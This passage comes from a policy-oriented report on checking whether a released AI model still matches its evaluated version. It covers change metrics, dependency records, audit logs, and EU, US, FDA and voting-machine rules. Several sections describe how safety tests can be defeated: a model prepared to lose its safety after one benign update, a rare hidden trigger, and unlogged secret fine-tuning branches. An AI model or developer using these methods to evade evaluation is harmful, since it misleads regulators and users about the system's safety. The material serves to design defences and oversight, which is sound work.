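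These studies also measured lost skills, whereas evaluators worry more about new harmful behaviour, which an average over ordinary prompts can easily miss. Suppose a hidden trigger appears in one prompt in a million and changes the answer completely, giving a KL divergence of 10 on that prompt. The average would rise by 0.00001, too little to notice. Clarke and colleagues' model would likewise have looked normal to anyone who never mentioned Michael.

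### Accidents and deliberate changes

For accidental changes, a combination of measures is probably good enough to decide which tests to repeat. The kind of step and the source of the data help show where behaviour may have changed. KL divergence on a broad set of prompts, with extra prompts about dangerous subjects, gives a rough idea of how much it has changed. A developer could record this figure without publishing the weights, and an approved program in a trusted execution environment could calculate it. Weight distance is a useful check for gross errors, such as serving the wrong checkpoint, but a poor measure of risk.

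Deliberate changes are much harder to limit. Bakman and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 3B to pass safety tests and then fail them after one more update on harmless data. The model responded safely to 95.4% of AdvBench requests before the update and only 8.5% after it. Updates on other general instructions reduced that share to 9.4% and 22.3%, but after an update on mathematics problems it was still 92.3%.

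This defeats several limits. Under the policy in the four-entry example, a developer could make 1,000 updates on 30,000 examples, but the fragile model needed only one update on 32 examples to change its behaviour. That update was ordinary fine-tuning on data from a public collection with nothing suspicious in it. An auditor could reproduce it exactly and find nothing wrong, because the developer had prepared the model before the evaluation began.

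The trick works because two models can give the same answers and still learn differently. In the mathematical version, the developer multiplies one matrix by A and the next by the inverse of A. A and its inverse cancel out, so every answer stays the same, but they alter how training changes the model. Bakman and colleagues prove that no test based only on a model's answers can rule this out. They leave open whether such extreme fragility arises in normal training.

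Repeating the safety tests on the released model would catch this fragile Llama immediately. Evaluators with access to the weights could also make a few harmless updates and check whether the model's behaviour collapses. They should vary the data and the size of the updates, since the mathematics problems hardly triggered the failure.

A developer that combined a prepared model with a rare trigger could defeat these checks too. No single limit on size, kind of step, data or average difference in answers can prevent that. Together, the limits can make cheating harder, because the developer would have to satisfy them all at once, but a small measured change does not prove that nobody tampered with the model.

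### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers still need to directly compare the changes developers make before release with the changes in evaluation results that follow. They could take several models and make a few hundred realistic late changes to each, including formatting, safety repairs, reinforcement learning and quantization. For every change, they would record each proposed measure of its size and run the same safety and capability tests before and after.

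Testers would also need to rerun the tests on unchanged models to measure how much the scores vary by chance. The tests should cover many kinds of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on a standard set of questions could misbehave in different ways. It recommends comparing each model with a similar one trained on harmless data, and testing behaviour outside the subject of the training.

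The researchers would choose a limit using half the models, then test it on the other half. A regulator needs to know how often a change that passes the limit still causes a serious shift, and even a strong average correlation wouldn't show that. If 300 changes passed and none caused a serious shift, the rate of serious shifts among similar changes would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. If weight distance passed this test, the simplest kind of record would be far more useful than the present evidence suggests. If only KL divergence passed, records would have to include comparisons of the models' answers.

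A second team, knowing the limit, would then try to make a harmful change that stayed within it. One success would show that the limit doesn't work against a dishonest developer, although it could still work against accidents.

Developers could start studying this without training anything new. They already save and test many checkpoints during post-training, so they could measure how much the model changes between neighbouring checkpoints and publish those measurements with the differences in test scores.

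## Can the record be complete?

Every entry in a signed record can be accurate while the record leaves out something that changes how the released system behaves. It may cover the weights but not the software around them, or omit a file that a step depended on. A developer can also train a second version and never log it.

### What a record of the weights leaves out

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted a false story of "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions for several hours. xAI blamed an "unauthorized change" to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI again blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, saying an outdated instruction had slipped in, according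 to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company traced the problem to an update of code upstream of the chatbot (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*), so a record would need to cover the code that assembles the prompt as well as the prompt's text. If xAI's accounts are right, the hash of Grok's weights could have stayed the same in both cases.

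Settings matter too. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before answering, in its programming tool Claude Code. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two other mistakes from the same period. A bug made the tool keep discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. Then a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic had seen no harm from that line in weeks of internal testing, but scores fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the line. None of the three changes affected programmers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

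Some products run several attempts in parallel and combine them or pick the best. If a single attempt at a task has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is 81%, even though the weights are the same. OpenAI usually treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses parallel computation, but tests Pro separately where parallel computation might affect the risks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published curves instead of a single score, showing how performance changed with reasoning effort.

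A filter can block an answer, rewrite it, or make the model try again. Tools connect the model to outside services, which change on their own schedules. Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt, and the operator can update that collection without changing the model. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that routing rules can send users to a different version of a model while every model file stays the same.

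The software that runs the model can also go wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and after a routine load balancing change, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes made the system drop the most likely next token. It appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

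A developer could record most of these components by hashing the prompt, filter settings, routing rules and serving software along with the weights. Such a record would have dated the changes at Anthropic and shown investigators where to look, but it would not have revealed that the new code contained bugs. Live web pages and other companies' services are harder to record because the developer can at best save what they returned.

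The number of possible configurations is also a problem. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of processor, each with its own optimizations, and OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use under one name. A model with two current versions, five levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of processor would have 30 configurations, not counting changes to the prompt. Evaluators will have tested only a few of them, so the record should identify which ones.

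### Four gaps in the supply chain

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems lack four properties that conventional software can have: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

Verifiability means that an outsider can establish that a file is what its producer claims. Cesarano and Monperrus regard training as unrepeatable, so they propose that outsiders rely on attestation only for training and check repeatable steps, such as file conversion and quantization, by repeating them and comparing hashes. This division doesn't always hold, because Gensyn has made pre-training exactly repeatable, and Liu and Tsai found that outsiders often can't repeat quantization from what publishers disclose.

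With proper versioning, an operator can restore an earlier system exactly, including the matching version of every component. Programmers use a lockfile for this, which fixes the version of every package a program needs, but AI systems have many dependencies that lockfiles don't include. For example, an adapter works properly only with the checkpoint it was trained on, and a filter may rely on how a particular model phrases its refusals. A company that builds on another developer's model can restore its own prompts and filters after a bad update, but it can't restore a model that the developer no longer serves. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public list of changes. They propose lockfiles for whole AI systems, backed by contracts that commit the developer to signed snapshots of the model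 it serves.

Observability is the ability to notice a change in behaviour and trace it to a cause. Ordinary programs often crash when their parts don't fit together, but an AI system usually keeps returning plausible answers. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a company that updates its document search, tightens a filter and edits its system prompt within two weeks, then can't tell which change made the answers worse. Anthropic had much the same problem with Claude Code. Its three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to follow no pattern. The proposed remedy is to tag every answer with the versions of the model, prompt, filter and settings that produced it, and to watch for shifts in the answers. With such tags, Anthropic could have sorted the complaints by configuration.

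Traceability means being able to list everything a model came from and everything made from it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the data where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them automatically.

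Ancestry is harder to record when a model has several parents, for example because a developer averaged the weights of two models or trained a small model to imitate a larger one. Cesarano and Monperrus write that the software frameworks SLSA and in-toto can't represent such cases. They would also have developers record decisions, such as the test score a checkpoint needed for release, because changing that threshold can change which checkpoint customers get without altering any training step. Companies have reasons to resist disclosure, which could reveal trade secrets or expose them to lawsuits over their data, so Cesarano and Monperrus expect that regulators or customers will have to demand it.

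### When an old test result still applies

Cesarano and Monperrus illustrate these gaps with incidents but don't measure how often undeclared dependencies cause trouble. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) measured this for a related problem in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*. After changing a system, developers would like to rerun only the tests the change could affect and reuse the other results. This is safe only if they know everything each test depends on.

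Mukhopadhyay and Nalla treat an old result as valid for a new version if it meets six conditions:

- Someone authorised to run that test signed the result.
- The rules for the test, including its list of dependencies, are the same as before.
- The intended use, setting and risk level are the same.
- Every item on the list of dependencies has the same hash in the new version as in the one tested.
- The result is not too old.
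- The system passed.

In the four-entry record, evaluators tested checkpoint 3fa9 and the company released 61b8. Under the fourth condition, the evaluators' results would no longer be valid, because any test of the model's behaviour depends on the weights, and their hash has changed. The developer could still reuse a result that doesn't depend on the weights, such as a security scan of the serving software.

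Mukhopadhyay and Nalla allow one way around this. The policy can define when two different files count as equivalent, for instance if they differ only in formatting, and reviewers can examine that definition. A bound on change would be one such definition. It would treat 61b8 as equivalent to 3fa9 because the weights had moved by less than some limit. The evidence that weight distance predicts behaviour poorly is therefore evidence against reusing test results on that basis.

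Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate, a program that allows or blocks the release of a new version, to enforce their conditions. A separate program, the planner, selects which tests to rerun. The gate determines which results the policy requires without using the planner's selection, so a faulty planner can waste time but can't get an untested version released. The table compares this gate with two weaker designs on nine faults and manipulations, all of which a gate should block.

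| Fault or manipulation | Gate that trusts the planner | Gate that checks only signatures | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a test that a change has affected | Released | Released | Blocked |
| The result comes from another deployment | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Someone edits a failing result after signing | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| The model's own team signs a robustness result | Released | Released | Blocked |
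| The result is too old | Blocked | Released | Blocked |
| The policy changed before release | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| The team declares a lower risk level | Released | Released | Blocked |
| A required test was never run | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| A test depends on something missing from its list | Released | Released | Released |

The full gate stopped eight of the nine, the gate that checked only signatures stopped three, and the gate that relied on the planner stopped one. In the last row, the definition of the groups compared in a fairness test had changed, but it wasn't on the test's list of dependencies. Every item on the list matched, so the full gate let the change through.

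### How often the lists are incomplete

To find out how common such omissions are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for managing machine-learning pipelines. A pipeline is a series of stages, such as cleaning data, training a model and evaluating it. Programmers list what each stage depends on, and DVC reruns the stage only when something on the list changes.

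The researchers collected 714 pipelines with 38,083 commits (saved changes). They worked out which stages DVC would have rerun after each commit, without running the pipelines, then analysed the code to see which other files each stage used. Reusing results according to the declared dependencies would have avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of commits, DVC would have reused at least one outdated result, because code or settings missing from the declared dependencies had changed. At least one such commit occurred in 218 pipelines (31%).

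Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed a real undeclared dependency in 36. Most of the changes were harmless, such as an added function that the stage didn't use. Fourteen could plausibly have altered the result, including one that rewrote the system prompt for AI agents under test. On these figures, about 1.2% of commits would have reused a result that was probably wrong.

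Evaluation stages had the worst record. They made up 15% of all stages but 29% of the outdated reuses.

For example, in January 2024 a programmer corrected one line in the pipeline that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses to value homes. The line was in the script that measures how fair the valuations are, and it had capped estimated values at 1 instead of making 1 the minimum. The script wasn't listed as a dependency of the stage that runs it, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found reuse of outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the maintainers added the scripts to the dependency lists, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards.

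Software can make the same repair automatically by adding all the code that a stage imports:

| Rule | Stages rerun | Commits reusing an outdated result | The same, counting changes to installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependencies only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared dependencies and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared dependencies, imported code and installed software | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
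| Rerun everything if an undeclared file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code was clearly the best trade-off. It cut outdated reuse from 3.3% of commits to 0.4% and added less than two percentage points to the work. The last column is a worst case in which any change to the installed software packages could affect every stage written in Python.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to rerun some of the affected stages before and after the change. Only three of the 40 they sampled ran properly and gave consistent results before the change. In one, the output changed because a programmer had added 13 items to an undeclared settings file. Three cases are too few for an estimate, but several other stages couldn't run because a file or software package was missing from their declarations.

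These figures come from public repositories, many of them course or personal projects, not from frontier AI laboratories. A commit is also a much smaller event than a model release. A large developer may keep better lists, or it may keep worse ones because its systems have more parts. The method can't detect every dependency, so the true rate in these projects could be higher. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also assume that authorised signers report honestly and that nobody tampers with the gate. Their results therefore cover mistakes and misbehaving teams, but not a company whose management wants to deceive a regulator, because it could control both the signers and the gate.

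### Rechecking results at random

Developers can look for missing dependencies by rerunning a random share of the tests whose results they would otherwise reuse. If they recheck a fraction r each time, and a missing dependency affects n releases, the chance that it escapes every check is:

```
(1 − r)ⁿ

r = 0.1     n = 20:    0.9²⁰  ≈ 0.12
r = 0.1     n = 50:    0.9⁵⁰  ≈ 0.005
r = 0.05    n = 20:    0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36
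```

With a 10% recheck rate, a missing dependency goes undetected through 20 releases about 12% of the time, which is more than a year and a half for a model updated monthly.

The formula assumes that a recheck always exposes the problem. In the audit, only 35% of the changes plausibly altered the output. At that rate, rechecking 10% of releases exposes the dependency in 3.5% of them, and the chance that it goes undetected through 20 releases rises to about 49%. Random variation in language models' test scores makes detection even harder.

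When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated 10% rechecks on the real project histories, adding each missing dependency once it was found removed at most 22% of the outdated reuse, because new files kept introducing new omissions. Switching to automatic dependency lists after the first discovery removed up to 55%, and using them from the start removed 87%. Random rechecks are therefore better for checking whether the lists are reliable than for repairing them.

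### Branches that nobody recorded

Better lists help a developer that wants a complete record, but a dishonest developer can keep a perfect record of one line of development and use a model from another. Suppose it logs the four steps from 3fa9 to 61b8, then secretly fine-tunes a copy of 3fa9 to make checkpoint d90a. A verifier who follows the chain back from 61b8 will find that every signature and hash is valid, and nothing in the chain points to d90a.

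If the developer serves an unlogged model to the public, outsiders may catch the omission by checking which model produces the answers, but they have no answers to check if the model is used only inside the company. A developer could also fine-tune the model ten times and log only the version with the best test scores, which would hide how much selecting that version had inflated its scores.

**Log witnesses.** A developer that controls its own log could show evaluators a history with d90a and customers a history without it. Witnesses are outside organisations that prevent this. Each one records the latest root it has seen for a log, checks that any new root only adds entries, and then signs it. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, lets readers require a minimum number of them before trusting an entry. If every reader requires signatures from three of the same five witnesses,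 any two readers share at least one witness. The developer could show them conflicting histories only if a shared witness signed both. Two readers who rely on entirely different witnesses don't have this protection.

Readers can also compare the roots they have received, which is called gossip. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis of public logs, finds that passing roots to a monitor is enough to detect conflicting histories, though it doesn't provide every guarantee the paper tests for. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording individual AI decisions, has no gossip or other method of its own for detecting conflicting histories.

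Witnesses ensure that everyone sees the same log, but they can't check whether the developer submitted everything. If the developer leaves out d90a, the log is still consistent, so the witnesses won't detect the omission.

Late entries also let developers choose which results to report. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) points out that someone who records a step offline could prepare two different results and decide later which to publish. The paper's remedy is to give each step an identifier computed from its input and its place in the workflow, and to accept only one result per identifier. A developer would then have to keep the first result it logged. But the rule would also prevent developers from recording an honest second attempt, and they often repeat a training run after a crash or a poor result. In addition, the rule applies to each recorder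 separately, so two recorders could log different results for the same step. Fixing either problem would require a signature from whoever assigns the work.

**Independent key holders.** That signature would be most useful if it came from someone outside the company. A cloud provider could number and sign every job it starts for the developer, so that a missing number would reveal an unrecorded job. Evaluators could sign the hash of the checkpoint they tested. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate applies the same principle within a company by rejecting a robustness result signed by the model's own team. But key holders can vouch only for what they see. A developer could train d90a in its own data centre, where the cloud provider wouldn't see the job, and a provider that sees only an encrypted job can count it but can't tell what it did.

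**Compute accounting.** Unrecorded training still uses chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify the entries. The inspectors then compare the total verified work with the most the chips could have done. If the unaccounted-for capacity is too small for a forbidden training run, the data centre has complied.

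The method was designed to rule out very large training runs and should work much better for those than for a small branch. Over ten days, a data centre with 10,000 processors has 2.4 million processor-hours. Even if inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 24,000 would be enough to repeat the 10 hours of fine-tuning in the four-entry record 2,400 times.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is more than 300,000 times the computation in the two rounds of fine-tuning, and a developer could pass off secret training as part of it. Inspectors also have to know about all the chips, because a developer could train d90a on a few that it never declared.

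**Whistleblowers.** Employees can reveal a branch even if it used very little computation. Scher and Thiergart note that whistleblower programmes and interviews have strong precedent and can test a wide range of claims, including those about models and development practices. Whistleblowing and interviews are probably the best protection against a secret model that many employees use, because any of them could report it. A fine-tuning run that one engineer can finish overnight is easier to hide.

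Staff also can't report what they haven't noticed. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find it.

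## How much change a rule could allow before a new evaluation

A record can show how far a model has changed since its evaluation, but somebody has to decide how much change is acceptable before the model needs a new evaluation. The EU, California and New York have rules about modified AI, but none sets a numerical limit on change between evaluation and release. US regulators of medical devices and voting machines have more experience with this problem because they approve software that manufacturers later want to change.

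### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.5, and for high-risk AI systems, used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing. The term "substantial modification" comes from the high-risk rules. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

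*Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, explains that a substantial modification is any change that may affect the system's compliance, such as a new operating system, or any change in its intended purpose. There is an exception for systems that keep learning while in use, which don't need a new assessment for changes that the company specified in advance and the original assessment covered. This exception is the closest the high-risk rules come to limiting how much a system can change, but it sets no numerical limit. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a think-tank paper published in June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

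A precise definition still wouldn't cover changes made between evaluation and release, because the Act counts only those made after a system reaches the market. The high-risk rules also don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to describe their changes as minor or to put off useful repairs.

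### The one-third threshold

The EU has a numerical threshold for changes to general-purpose models, but it helps decide who has legal duties rather than when a model needs a new evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

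Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold can be compared with two examples of late training from earlier sections, the fine-tuning in the four-entry record and ten days of reinforcement learning on 10,000 processors:

```
threshold:                   3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations
fine-tuning in the record:   1.5 × 10¹⁹, about 1/670,000 of the threshold
reinforcement learning:      about 3.6 × 10²⁴, just over a third of the threshold
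```

A company fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights would need to train it on about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The two rounds of fine-tuning in the record used 25 million tokens.

The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose. It wanted the threshold to determine who must document a model, adopt a copyright policy and assess the risks when one company builds on another's work. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not make a company a provider, and the guidelines say that few current modifications may be large enough. The threshold is a fraction of the original computation because the same change takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed number would be stricter for companies that modify large models.

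A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fallback, which for the most capable models is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The ten days of reinforcement learning would exceed the fallback but not the threshold calculated from the true figure, so the same modification could have different legal consequences depending on what the company knew. The fallback could also change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ figure, but it hadn't committed to doing so.

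The one-third threshold can't limit changes between evaluation and release because it doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after pre-training begins, including quantization and merging weights, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The evaluated and released versions are therefore legally one model, however much the developer changed it in between. Developers of the most capable models must still assess risks throughout the lifecycle, including those from late changes.

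Applying the threshold to developers wouldn't help much either, because ten training examples can remove much of a model's resistance to harmful requests, as the experiments on small changes showed.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they meet them by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under the code, they run light evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout the model's life. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and must justify them. It might run the tests after a certain amount of training, at a new stage of development, or when it gives the model more computation per answer.

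Developers must carry out a full risk assessment before release, and again if they have reason to believe that their earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets this as covering significant updates to existing models. Developers don't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. They decide which parts those are, and the AI Office could check their decision against a signed record.

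The code also requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer can do without them if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another model, or if it can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code sets a minimum of 20 business days for evaluation, which is longer than evaluators have usually had, but that time is less useful if the developer keeps training the model in the meantime.

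### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar reporting rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the rule applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

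Neither state defines how much modification is substantial. Large developers must instead explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Each company therefore sets its own limit publicly. If a company promised to report any late change that moved a safety score by five points, a regulator could check that promise against the signed record.

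Both laws require a developer that substantially modifies a model to publish a report, but neither requires it to test the model or bring back the evaluators. The developer can publish the report on the day of deployment, so outsiders may not learn of the change until users get the new version.

### The US voluntary framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

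Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest period would leave just enough time for an evaluation of the length recommended in the EU code if the government receives the final model on the first day. As of early November, officials were withholding details of the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether a company has to resubmit a model that it changes after the government's tests.

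### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical software before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device.

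Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changing a device should describe the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. It should also explain how the manufacturer will make and test each change, including the data, the retraining method and the results required for release, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make any change within it without applying again.

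Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the updated version still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of 2,000 scans, with no more false alarms than before. If the new version finds only 91%, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company also wants the software to look for tumours, it needs a new authorisation because the intended use has changed.

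This approach limits the results of a change instead of its size. The weights may change by 0.1% or 10%, as long as the software passes the agreed tests. This suits AI models well, because the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. Developers also know about many late changes in advance, such as quantization and formatting work. Before testing begins, they could agree with evaluators on these changes and on the tests each changed version must pass.

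General-purpose models are harder to cover with such a plan. The stroke software has one job, and experts can establish the right answer for each scan. Nobody can list every task that a model like GPT-5.5 will perform, so a new version could pass all the agreed tests and still have a serious new fault. Evaluators would also have to keep some tests secret so that a developer couldn't train the model to pass them.

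### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems, although each state decides whether to require its certification. Accredited laboratories examine the source code and test the system. A laboratory also produces a trusted build by compiling the reviewed code in a clean, controlled environment and recording hashes of the resulting files. Election officials can later compare these hashes with the software on their machines.

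Changing a certified system normally requires more testing, but the commission has a shorter procedure for minor changes, which it calls de minimis. The manufacturer describes the change and explains why it is minor. The laboratory must agree that the change won't materially alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability or operation, and the commission must approve it. A change doesn't qualify if there is an identifiable possibility that it will affect performance.

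AI evaluators could adopt the trusted build for the last steps before release. An inspector inside the developer's data centre could quantize the checkpoint that evaluators tested and convert it to the serving format. Nobody would then have to trust the developer's account of those steps. The short procedure for minor changes also divides responsibility usefully, because the manufacturer can propose that a change is minor but can't make the final decision.

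The laboratory's judgement is harder to reproduce for AI models, because its engineers can read the changed lines of code, while evaluators can't read a model's weights. Election officials also have physical access to the voting machines, whereas most users reach an AI model through the developer's servers and can't hash it themselves. Finally, AI models change too often for a certification process that takes months.

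### When an audit expires

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate until they had reviewed it.

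Under one proposal, different parts of an audit would follow different schedules. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, further post-training or a serious incident could trigger an additional review. Software would continuously monitor settings and the behaviour of the public interface. Developers would tell auditors about planned changes in advance, and auditors would avoid overreacting to minor ones.

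This is a better model for AI than a certificate that stays valid until the next scheduled audit, but someone still has to define a material change. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should require recertification, whereas financial auditing has materiality thresholds. A strict definition could make certificates nearly useless, because monthly updates would keep them suspended for most of the year.

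### Designing a rule

A rule could avoid this by requiring different amounts of testing for different changes. The table gives one possible version, which combines the FDA's advance approval with the independent check used for voting machines.

| Change | Required testing | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| File conversion | Confirm that outputs match on a sample of prompts | Developer |
| Quantization by an agreed method | A short set of safety and capability tests on the quantized copy | Developer, and an inspector who repeats the step |
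| Fine-tuning within an agreed purpose, dataset and amount of computation | The same tests, plus tests of the behaviour being changed and a review of the data | Developer and evaluators |
| Unplanned reinforcement learning, a merged model or powerful new tools | A new evaluation of every risk the change could affect | Evaluators |
| Urgent repair after release | Brief internal tests first, then outside tests by a fixed deadline | Developer first, evaluators later |

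The first two rounds of fine-tuning in the four-entry record would fall under the third row if the developer had agreed on them in advance. Otherwise, the evaluators should decide which parts of their work to repeat, because a developer close to a launch date has a strong incentive to call a change small.

The limit should apply to the total change since the last full evaluation, not the change since the previous release, because small changes can add up. Suppose a rule allows each monthly update to reduce the share of harmful requests a model refuses by up to two percentage points. A model that refused 97% when evaluators tested it could refuse only 73% a year later, without any single update breaking the rule. Certificates should also expire after a fixed period even if the model stays the same, because attackers may find new ways to misuse it.

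A rule that required a new evaluation after a very small drop in score would send back many unchanged models, because scores vary by chance. On a 500-question test where a model averages 95%, a second run will score at least one point lower about a quarter of the time, if chance affects each run independently. Raising the threshold from one point to three reduces these false alarms to about 2%. But with 20 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be about 30%.

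Evaluators should therefore respond to an alarm by first repeating that test with more questions. They would start a wider review only if the decline persisted. They should set stricter triggers for rare, serious behaviour.

Evaluators should fully retest a random share of the releases that appear to need only light testing. This would show how often the rule misses something important, and a dishonest developer couldn't be sure that a small change would escape scrutiny. If the retests rarely found problems, regulators could relax the limits. They currently have too little evidence to choose a precise limit on weight changes or computation, so test results are a safer basis for the first rules.

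Regulators already make exceptions for urgent repairs. The FDA generally doesn't require advance review of updates that only strengthen a device's cybersecurity, and the Election Assistance Commission has a provisional procedure for emergency modifications shortly before an election. An AI developer could likewise block a working jailbreak immediately, then sign the change, notify evaluators within a day and give them access to the old and new versions for retesting.

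This exception should apply only after release. Before release, the public isn't using the model, so the developer can delay the launch while evaluators check the repair. If staff are using the model, the developer can restrict their access until then. Even after release, restoring an earlier version or temporarily disabling a feature may be safer than rushing out newly trained weights, because evaluators have already tested the earlier version.
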